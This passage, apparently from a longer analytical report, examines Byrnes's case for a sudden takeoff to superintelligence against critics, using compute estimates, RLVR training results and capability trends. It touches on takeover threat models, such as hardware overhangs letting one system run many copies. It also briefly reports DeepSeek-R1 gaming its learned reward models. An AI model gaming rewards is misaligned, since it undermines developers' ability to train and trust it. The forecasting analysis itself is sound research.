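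The interval is short partly because Byrnes starts counting only when the new method does something impressive that existing AI cannot do, such as helping with AI research or opening up a huge market. Until then, he expects it to resemble probabilistic programming today, a branch of computing that has enthusiasts and a few niche uses but little wider attention. Suppose the new method gains a steady ten points a year on some scale of ability, and superintelligence is at 100. If language models score 20, the new method overtakes them eight years before it reaches superintelligence. If they score 85, it overtakes them only eighteen months before.

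Better language models therefore make a short interval more plausible, but they also make the world before it less like today's. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive in a world not wildly different from the present one, without the years of economic upheaval that Christiano predicts. In the discussion beneath *Foom & Doom 1*, he loosely compared language models to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that those programs played well, so the comparison implies that language models would first automate a substantial share of human work. A new method would then beat the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. Byrnes had already called the analogy imperfect, but Greenblatt's version is closer to a gradual takeoff followed by a jump than to a small project producing superintelligence without warning.

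### Whether the brain proves that a better method exists

Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as the main source of human intelligence. It has about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. The instructions for building the cortex must fit in the genome, which is fairly small. This one design was enough for all of modern science and technology, which is also part of Yudkowsky's argument from evolution.

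Byrnes concludes from this that neither people nor AI systems will need to do research and development each time someone applies AI to a new job. He expects one AI design to pick up new jobs in the same way that a person gets better at piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, by practising for a few hours. In contrast, many economists expect people to do that research and development, and researchers who focus on language models expect other AI systems to do it eventually.

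If such a powerful method existed, a gradualist would expect somebody to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat from 2025 and the original Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that has carried a million-dollar prize for years and might still turn out to have a short proof. The suitcases and the bat are weak examples, because little money was spent looking for them. The Riemann hypothesis is a better one, but nobody could sell a weaker version of a proof, whereas somebody might be able to sell a partly working learning method.

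Byrnes says that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. This supports his claim that the method is hard to find, but it isn't evidence that the last part of the search will be quick.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer, disputes that a much better method exists in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He argues that evolution explored designs for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and arrived at similar solutions in distant lineages, and that AI researchers have since rediscovered them in neural networks. A design many times more efficient would have to be very different from everything evolution and engineers have tried, so he considers a hard takeoff possible but unlikely. However, people learn from far fewer words than language models do. Unless inherited structure explains most of that difference, current methods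 probably lack something the brain has.

Other critics accept the brain as a model but doubt that its method is a single discovery. One commenter reasoned that evolution proceeds by small, individually useful steps, so the brain may depend on many separate innovations. If there were twenty, researchers might find a few, build an unimpressive or very expensive AGI, and then spend years on the rest. Byrnes replied that an AI without the essential parts wouldn't do anything impressive. It would work badly at first, but mostly before the period he is measuring.

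His reply is consistent, but he does not explain why nearly all of the twenty innovations should come before the first impressive result. They could just as well be spread before and after it. One possible reason, given by another commenter, is that engineers who copy a finished design need not follow the order in which it evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. A rat's brain might also already contain all the important ideas, in which case researchers who had copied it could make much of the remaining progress by enlarging it.

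Byrnes himself expects sudden improvement because he cannot think of anything that would slow progress after the first impressive result. A gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If researchers did get stuck, he expects them to find the missing tricks in about 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang". Nobody has yet worked out from those papers how the cortex works, although they might be much easier to use once somebody understood the outline. Greenblatt thinks it is possible but unlikely that researchers would put the pieces together so quickly, especially before AI can automate AI research. He notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that developing such models still took many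 years of work.

### Whether developers could add imitation

The claim that the new method gets no ability by copying matters because copying made language models useful early. Byrnes argues that people learn from each other differently. If Alice hears Bob say something she does not understand, she asks him what he means, whereas a language model trained on Bob's words becomes more likely to repeat them. Children who grow up without a full language can also create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not invent grammar.

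Greenblatt mainly objects that developers can add imitation to almost any method. The brain may learn little by copying, but an artificial version could first train on enormous amounts of the best human data. That would make it useful sooner, at a lower level of general ability, and its progress through the human range would be smoother. Developers might also combine early versions of the new method with language models, so that it builds on existing trends instead of starting from nothing.

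Byrnes answered that a reflex to repeat Bob's words would hinder Alice's understanding. Predicting what Bob would say would help her, but Byrnes calls this predictive learning and distinguishes it from imitation. He also doubted that parts of the brain's method would improve language models, because he thinks the cortex is the important part and developers already know the others, such as feedback loops and learning from errors in predicted reward.

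Greenblatt argued that if human data lets a system progress more steadily through the human range, it smooths the takeoff, whether one calls the process imitation or prediction. He seems right, because human text contains much knowledge that any learner would otherwise have to rediscover, and developers will want a system that can use it. One reader of Byrnes's 2022 comment had predicted that developers would use advances in RL to make language models better at reasoning before they used them to build a rival, and developers have since done so with RLVR. But this does not prove that the same combination would work with a brain-like system, and Byrnes could accept Greenblatt's argument for other methods while rejecting it for the one he has in mind.

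Another commenter pointed out that a brain-like system may slow down near the human level. People learn faster with teachers and books, and an AI that learned from human culture in the same way would eventually have no teacher better than itself. AlphaZero is an imperfect comparison because most research has nothing like self-play to replace a better teacher.

### The dispute over computing power

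Byrnes estimated how much hardware a human-level AI would need in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal. Byrnes argued for no more than 10^14 signals a second and one operation per signal, which gives at most 10^14 operations a second. The RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU of the time, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. He also estimated that the brain stores at most 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in that card's memory.

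Byrnes regarded 10^14 as a very conservative upper limit, because a computer could use the brain's learning method without simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes thought avoiding the simulation might reduce the requirement by another factor of 100, though he didn't justify the number. He gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed.

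Forecasters on Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 operations a second, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit. He suggested that the difference might come partly from definitions. He meant an AI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, while a very large and inefficient language model might pass the easier test in the Metaculus question.

A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that only a small share of the brain's connections are active at any moment, while a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers. If one connection in 100 is active, a GPU that processes all of them needs 10^16 operations to do 10^14 useful ones. This correction would cancel Byrnes's extra factor of 100, but neither factor is well established.

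Training takes much more computation than running. Byrnes expects training with the new method to take about 1,000 times less computation than training language models did in 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, so his figure comes to 2 × 10^22. Cannell estimates 10^24 to 10^26 operations on GPUs by multiplying the brain's activity by a learning period of about 32 years. The table shows how long each amount of training would take if every chip performed 10^15 operations a second and the work were divided perfectly among the chips. Large training runs usually reach about half of full speed or less, so real times would be at least twice as long.

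| Estimate | Operations needed | Time on ten chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2 × 10^22 | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| Cannell, low | 10^24 | 3.2 years | 28 hours |
| Cannell, high | 10^26 | 317 years | 116 days |

If Byrnes's estimate is right, a small group could train such a system in weeks on hardware that tens of thousands of people and organizations could obtain. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, because a single gaming GPU would be too slow. If Cannell's high estimate is right, only a large company or a government could train one. But the companies that train language models could do so under either of Cannell's estimates, so his figures are stronger evidence against a small group building the system than against the system improving suddenly.

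Cannell also used his estimate against takeoffs that depend on self-improvement. In 2023 he calculated that all the high-end GPUs in the world could perform about 10^26 operations a day. If training a human-level AI took 10^26 operations and training the next level took ten times as many, an AI that controlled every one of those GPUs would still need more than a week to train the next level. The objection is weaker now that there are more GPUs. It is also weaker against Byrnes, whose takeoff does not require ever larger training runs.

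Cannell separately argues that the AlphaZero comparison offers little support for the claim that a general system could pass human level without much training. AlphaZero surpassed people by playing far more games than anyone could in a lifetime, so it was no more efficient than a human at learning from experience. Go is also a very simple world, which a small network can predict perfectly.

Byrnes asks what the bottleneck could be, and Greenblatt answers that the first versions would be much less efficient than later ones. Even if a gaming GPU is eventually enough to train a superintelligence, he expects that more than a year earlier somebody would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. An early version might, for example, need 1,000 times more computation than a human lifetime to match top experts, and he thinks removing that inefficiency would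 take a while.

Byrnes had already disputed this order in 2023. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a university group or a start-up might discover the method and then try to reach human level on the machines it had. In *Foom & Doom 1* he added that researchers would remove most of the inefficiency while the method still seemed irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten to weeks. That is plausible for slow code, but less so for inefficiencies that require a new idea to remove. Byrnes's 75% estimate assumed that people, or the AI itself, had already spent a few years improving the algorithm.

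### What language models suggest about the speed of improvement

The disagreement with Greenblatt led Byrnes to ask what developers had changed to make language models more efficient. Greenblatt's slow transition is likely if a new method usually improves a thousandfold through a long series of discoveries. But if researchers come close to a method's limit soon after they find it, the first impressive version may need little more work.

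*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency each had added. Together, these innovations made training less than ten times more efficient. They estimated that other innovations described in the literature added less than another factor of ten.

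Byrnes uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He attributes much of the missing gain to the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the size of the model. If that advantage were ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, an analyst could record a tenfold improvement in algorithms between those years even if nobody had invented anything. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.

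He checked this against nanochat, a small language model that costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost had fallen roughly 600-fold. Byrnes suggested that, roughly, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, a better learning algorithm 5, engineering for the particular chips 2.5 and better training text 8. He does not expect brain-like AGI to depend on a stock of training text, so only the algorithm and the chip engineering, a combined factor of 12.5, are the kind of improvement that could delay it.

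Commenters objected that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were too small to detect benefits that appear only in large models, and that recent models use dozens of techniques they didn't test. One of the researchers answered that they had deliberately stopped at 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, reports much faster gains. It estimates that the computation needed to reach an existing level of capability falls 60-fold per year, or 16-fold using the median trend. Its overall forecast for the next year is a 20-fold drop, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Developers who are catching up may benefit from better training data as well as better algorithms, so this rate and Byrnes's 30% do not measure quite the same thing.

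A low rate of improvement could mean that researchers came close to the limit almost immediately, as Byrnes believes, or that the remaining improvements are hard to find. If they are hard to find, Greenblatt's transition would take longer. Removing a thousandfold inefficiency would take 26 years at an improvement of 30% a year, compared with a little over two years at 20-fold a year.

Byrnes does not treat the history of language models as strong evidence for either side. If he has read it correctly, their core algorithm was close to its limit early on, but their abilities still took years to develop because developers had to build data centres and collect better data. His expectation that the new system would improve faster therefore depends on his claims that, unlike language models, it would not rely on training data and would need very little computation.

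### Byrnes's view in 2026

Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, interviewed Byrnes in early 2026, after coding agents based on language models had become much more capable. Byrnes said that if he had been forced to make a prediction earlier, he would probably have been surprised by what they could do. He also stopped saying that language models would "plateau". He now claims only that they will remain weaker than people in some important respects, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming able to run a company.

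Byrnes thinks the main weakness of language models is in building up new knowledge over long periods. Humanity developed language, mathematics and science without outside help. He does not think millions of language models would do the same if they spent thousands of years in a sealed box with a simulated world to explore. Nobody can run that test, but he also gave a smaller one. If he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and kept it off the internet, he guesses that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would be worse at using it than he would be. In July 2026 he still maintained, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, that language models get most of their power from imitation.

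He still expected a sudden takeoff. He told Liron that he expected the new kind of AI to go from something almost nobody had heard of to radical superintelligence in "a year or two years or less than a year". In his view, self-improvement could make this faster but was not the reason for it. Once developers could build one human-level AI, they could speed it up and run a million cooperating copies, which he already counted as superintelligence.

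Byrnes declined to describe the new method in detail because he does not think the world is ready for it. That is a reasonable precaution if he is right, but outsiders therefore cannot check some of the reasons behind his figures. He did say that the method's reinforcement learning need not be unusual, and he expects "mundane RL" combined with a better learning algorithm and a better model of the world.

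### Three conditions behind the argument

If the reinforcement learning is ordinary, saying that a hard takeoff "arises from RL" leaves out most of the explanation. Byrnes's system is not limited to human-level ability, comes from a neglected line of research and needs little computing power. Reinforcement learning makes the first of these properties more likely but does not imply the other two. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was not limited to human-level ability, but it came from a well-funded laboratory and used a lot of hardware.

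Suppose the method is neglected and needs little computing power, but can only produce AI as good as the best human scientists. Its developers could still run many copies of that AI on existing chips. Nvidia had reportedly sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, so if one card could run one artificial scientist, those cards could have run 130,000. The change would be sudden, although AI better than the best scientists would have to come from research by the copies, as in Good's argument. Whether the method has a ceiling therefore affects how far the takeoff goes more than how suddenly it begins.

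Suppose that the method has no ceiling and needs little computing power, but that thousands of people are working on it. If only 30 person-years of work remained, 1,000 researchers could finish in 11 days, provided they could divide it up perfectly. But Byrnes's reasoning in 2022 implies that researchers in a popular field use up the easy improvements and train their best models on nearly as much computing power as they can get. Christiano's objection is strongest in such a field. The takeoff might still be fast, but it would be less of a surprise, and one project would be less likely to lead it alone.

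Even a promising method could stay neglected. In the interview, Byrnes compared language models to aeroplanes and brain-like AGI to a rocket. A heat-resistant tile improves a rocket but does nothing for an aeroplane, so an aircraft company has no reason to pay for one. Similarly, research on a new kind of AI could look worthless to companies that sell language models until most of the new system's parts existed. This is a better explanation of how a valuable method could stay obscure than the examples of suitcases and baseball bats.

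Finally, suppose that the method has no ceiling and few people work on it, but that training takes 10^26 operations. A small group could not afford this and would have to persuade investors, who would want to see a weaker version work first. Every failed experiment would also use up time on scarce chips. A company that already owned 10,000 suitable chips could finish the run in about four months at full speed, and one with 100,000 could finish in 12 days. Whether the system improves suddenly therefore depends on how much computing power the method needs compared with what its developer already has. If the method needs more, the developer has to get more chips first, however good the algorithm is.

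Of the three conditions, spare computing power contributes most to the speed of the takeoff and neglect to the surprise. But a method could meet all three and still require twenty difficult discoveries between its first impressive result and superintelligence. Byrnes rules this out by estimating that the gap would take 0 to 30 person-years of work to close. He bases that estimate mainly on his view that intelligence has a simple core and on his inability to think of a bottleneck.

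## What happened when reinforcement learning was added to language models

Byrnes's new system does not exist yet, but developers have already combined reinforcement learning with models that learned from human text. OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them with RLVR. Their history is a partial test of the argument for sudden improvement, because the new training rewarded correct answers whether or not they resembled human text, and the developers already owned far more chips than it needed at first.

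### RLVR on one problem

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 13. The developer has stored the answer, which is 9. Training then goes through five steps.

1. The pretrained model writes 16 separate attempts. It picks its words with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It ignores the reasoning. Suppose four attempts end in 9.
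3. The program compares each reward r_i with the rest of the group to get a weight, A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation). Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these weights.
5. The adjusted model moves on to other problems. When it next meets a problem of this kind, perhaps seven attempts in 16 succeed.

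A correct attempt gets more weight when fewer of the attempts are correct. Its weight would have been +3.87 if it had been the only correct one of the 16, and +0.26 if 15 had been correct. The checker can also reward bad reasoning, since a random guess at the remainder will be 9 about once in 13 tries.

This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). To stop one batch of answers from changing the model too much, it maximizes the average of

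$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D,$$

where ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With ε at 0.2, a correct attempt earns no further credit once it has become 1.2 times as probable. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

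### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the clearest large example. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on examples of good reasoning. The model attempted 32 problems 16 times each in every training step, and wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. It earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.

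The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. It scored 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers to each problem was used. During training, its answers grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

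Performance also jumped late in the run, at step 8,200, when the engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. The model could evidently make use of longer answers than the old limit allowed, so this was a small overhang that people released by changing a setting.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this RL run at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining. A fivefold gain in score for so little extra computation is weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than it seems, because the run started from a very capable model. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore had many examples to imitate during pretraining, even though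 it went through no separate stage of imitation before RL.

R1-Zero's success was also narrow. The model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at general writing. To produce the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company added human-style examples and rewards from networks trained to judge answers. These additions raised the score on a test of general instructions from 24.7 to 87.6, but the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. The researchers used the rewards from these networks for only the last 400 steps, because the model tended to find ways to increase them without giving better answers.

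### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

The pretrained model might already have been able to solve most of these problems, but only occasionally. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model would still solve only A.

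Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models did better on one attempt, but the pretrained or instruction-tuned models they started from overtook them when each was given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. During another training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. On the AIME, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that its RL-trained version could solve.

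Lucky guesses explain little of the starting model's success. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve. They concluded that current RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

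That conclusion needs some care, because producing a correct answer occasionally is a weak kind of ability. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so it could have played a superhuman game by luck, but it needed self-play to do so reliably. A better measure of what RL adds is how many attempts the system would have needed without it. That number is astronomical for Go, but it was tens or hundreds in these experiments. RL had saved roughly the work of making a few hundred attempts and using an answer key to pick the best, which is useful but much less than AlphaGo Zero gained.

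Later experiments found exceptions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained one model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family on mathematics. Their results there mostly matched those of Yue and colleagues. But on a planning puzzle that the Qwen model had rarely solved, RL raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. They also note earlier reports that longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

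They then compared the methods that the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after RL. After RL, it used fewer methods per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 attempts before RL compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 attempts after RL used a faster search. These methods may not be new to the model, because a method that the original model used 1% of the time would be absent from 16 attempts about 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL could widen the range of solved problems just by making such rare methods common.

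In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which tokens in a model's answers account for the gain from RL. RL had raised a small Qwen model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the answers, but substituted the RL-trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens but raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

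The researchers tried sharpening the original model's probabilities, which made it more likely to choose what it already preferred. This brought no consistent gain on the AIME, so it could not explain the effect of RL. RL had therefore added some decisions that the original model would not normally make, although that model could carry out nearly all the steps that followed from them. Ordinary RL had also discarded something useful, because with 256 attempts the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL-trained model alone solved 61.4%.

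On this evidence, RLVR mainly redirects abilities that came from pretraining, and sometimes makes a rarely used method the usual one. But the experiments are small: Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a version from step 460. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would take a model beyond the abilities it started with. Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that more RL steadily improved both pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems, and that accuracy also rose on problems outside the training set. However, Meta is describing its own product, and 16 attempts are too few to settle the question, because the reversals that Yue and colleagues found often appeared only with more attempts.

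### How the gains grow with computing power

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much more progress developers could make with additional RL. He distinguished two ways an RL-trained model can improve on its predecessor: it can reason better in an answer of the same length, or it can benefit from writing more when its predecessor would not have. Ord found some improvement at a fixed length in early reasoning models, but most of the gain came from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long.

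Developers pay for the gain from training once, but users pay for the gain from longer answers every time they use the model. Longer answers also shrink the hardware overhang, in which the chips that trained a model could run about 350,000 artificial workers. If each worker has to write 30 times as many tokens to do the same job, those chips can run fewer than 12,000.

Ord also compared the slopes of two charts OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in the length of reasoning raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% by RL alone would require 10,000 times as much training. A chart for o3, the next model, fitted the same pattern.

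Developers could at first scale up RL with little extra computation because it began as a tiny part of training. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concluded that the period of gains from little extra computation was nearly over. On his account, the first reasoning models exploited an overhang that developers used up within about a year.

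Khatri and colleagues measured such curves directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that success on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as computation C increases:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first two of these tenfold increases add 16 points each, and the third adds 3. The middle of the curve looks straight when each step along the computation axis is a tenfold increase, so the curve is compatible with Ord's straight lines.

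A developer who knows the early part of such a curve can predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to 100,000 and came very close to the actual result. This counts against expecting RLVR to produce surprises within a single run. Cheng and colleagues found that such forecasts were more reliable for some subjects and mixtures of training problems than for others.

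The ceiling applies only to a particular model, method and set of problems. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and larger models had higher ceilings. Ord's figures also describe particular methods, and he read them from charts on which OpenAI had not labelled the amounts of computation. A better method or a larger pretrained model could therefore make progress possible again with little extra computation for a while. Many such improvements in succession would look like the ordinary industrial research that Christiano expects.

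### Why long tasks teach slowly

A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.81 when it is 25% and only 0.08 when it is 1%. An answer of 10,000 tokens may teach the model less than one bit, whereas pretraining on 10,000 tokens supplies 10,000 separate corrections. Ord estimated that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining from the same amount of computation.

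As in chess, the reward also doesn't show which step mattered. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this among the basic limitations of RLVR, since GRPO gives every token of an answer the same weight. If the model makes a mistake in its third line and corrects it in its thirtieth, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Over millions of answers, these misplaced rewards partly cancel out, but longer answers need more repetitions. AlphaGo Zero's search made up for this by providing better moves to copy at every turn, but RLVR has nothing equivalent.

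On hard problems, it is also common for every attempt in a group to fail, and the model learns nothing from such a group. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no success. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the problem is especially severe in subjects that are new to the model. Self-play adjusts its difficulty automatically, but RLVR has no endless supply of research problems that are always just hard enough.

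Long tasks also slow training, because each step has to wait for a set of attempts to finish. Suppose training needs 10,400 successive steps, as it did for R1-Zero. If an attempt takes a minute, the run lasts about a week. If it takes an hour, the run lasts about 14 months, and if it takes a day, about 28 years. More chips allow more attempts at once, but they don't shorten an attempt that has to wait for an experiment to finish. Guo and colleagues met a mild form of this problem in software engineering, where slow tests kept them from using RL on a large scale. DeepSeek-R1 improved little on its predecessor in that area.

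Developers can shorten the wait by overlapping attempts with training, rewarding partial progress or practising on shorter tasks. But many tasks have no reliable checker. A recent guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), advises developers to make tasks checkable where possible, but says they mostly can't for open-ended helpfulness. A hard takeoff driven by RLVR would therefore require skills from short, checkable tasks to carry over to long ones such as running a research programme. Cheng and colleagues found that such transfer is unreliable even between short tasks. On many other tests, training on the same mathematics problems raised one of their two models' scores and lowered the other's.

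### A step and a bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

If RLVR caused a jump in general ability, broad measures of progress should show it. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives some of the index's values, including a later one for GPT-6 Astra.

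| Release | Model | Reasoning model | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 130.0 | Fixed |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Yes | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Yes | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | No | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
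| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Yes | 150.0 | Fixed |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 167 | |

The best score rose by 6.6 points in the twelve weeks ending with o1-mini's release. Models without this kind of reasoning gained about 6 points a year, or 1.4 points in twelve weeks. By Grace's measure, o1-mini was about ten months ahead of the old trend, or three months if its true score was at the bottom of the interval and thirteen if it was at the top. The full o1 was about 19 months ahead. These steps are real but small compared with Christiano's estimate of ten years for Go. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses an earlier edition of the index, gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, about 7 points above GPT-3.5. The step to o1-mini was therefore no larger than one that came mostly from pretraining.

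DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison because the company built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the same pretrained model. V3 scored 133.1, and R1, released 25 days later, scored 139.7. The 6.6-point gain is about what the older kind of progress produced in a year. It comes from all of R1's extra training, including examples and learned judges, and from its longer answers.

After the step, the best score kept rising at about 14 points a year, more than twice the rate of models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether a step followed by faster growth describes the data better than a steady trend or an accelerating curve. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used each to predict the following months, and repeated this as they added newer models. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and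 non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't rule out a continuing acceleration.

Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. The three measures on which progress did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The faster trend may therefore overstate progress in other areas.

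The index also has no natural unit. *General capability* compares it to IQ, because the size of the gain each point represents depends on the modelling assumptions. On another scale, the line after 2024 could curve upwards or flatten out. This affects the comparison between DeepSeek's two models less, because both score in the same part of the scale.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. Most of the tasks involve software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

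The horizon had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold each year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* calculates that the newer figures imply about tenfold growth a year. It predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable part of computing budgets. Ord predicted something similar, but later data do not yet show the slowdown. Epoch's index rose by another 17 points in the eleven months after Ord's prediction, although that gain may have come from better pretraining or longer answers as well as RL.

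METR warns against reading much into its latest values. In March 2026 it corrected its model, which reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. Its collection contains few tasks long enough to test the strongest systems, so it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The website Globaia gives the horizon as roughly 17 hours in April 2026, past that limit. The series can't show whether progress sped up further after that, but it does show that models became much better at tasks lasting several hours. They improved despite the poor signal that RL gets from long tasks, so either skills transferred from shorter tasks or developers found ways around the problem.

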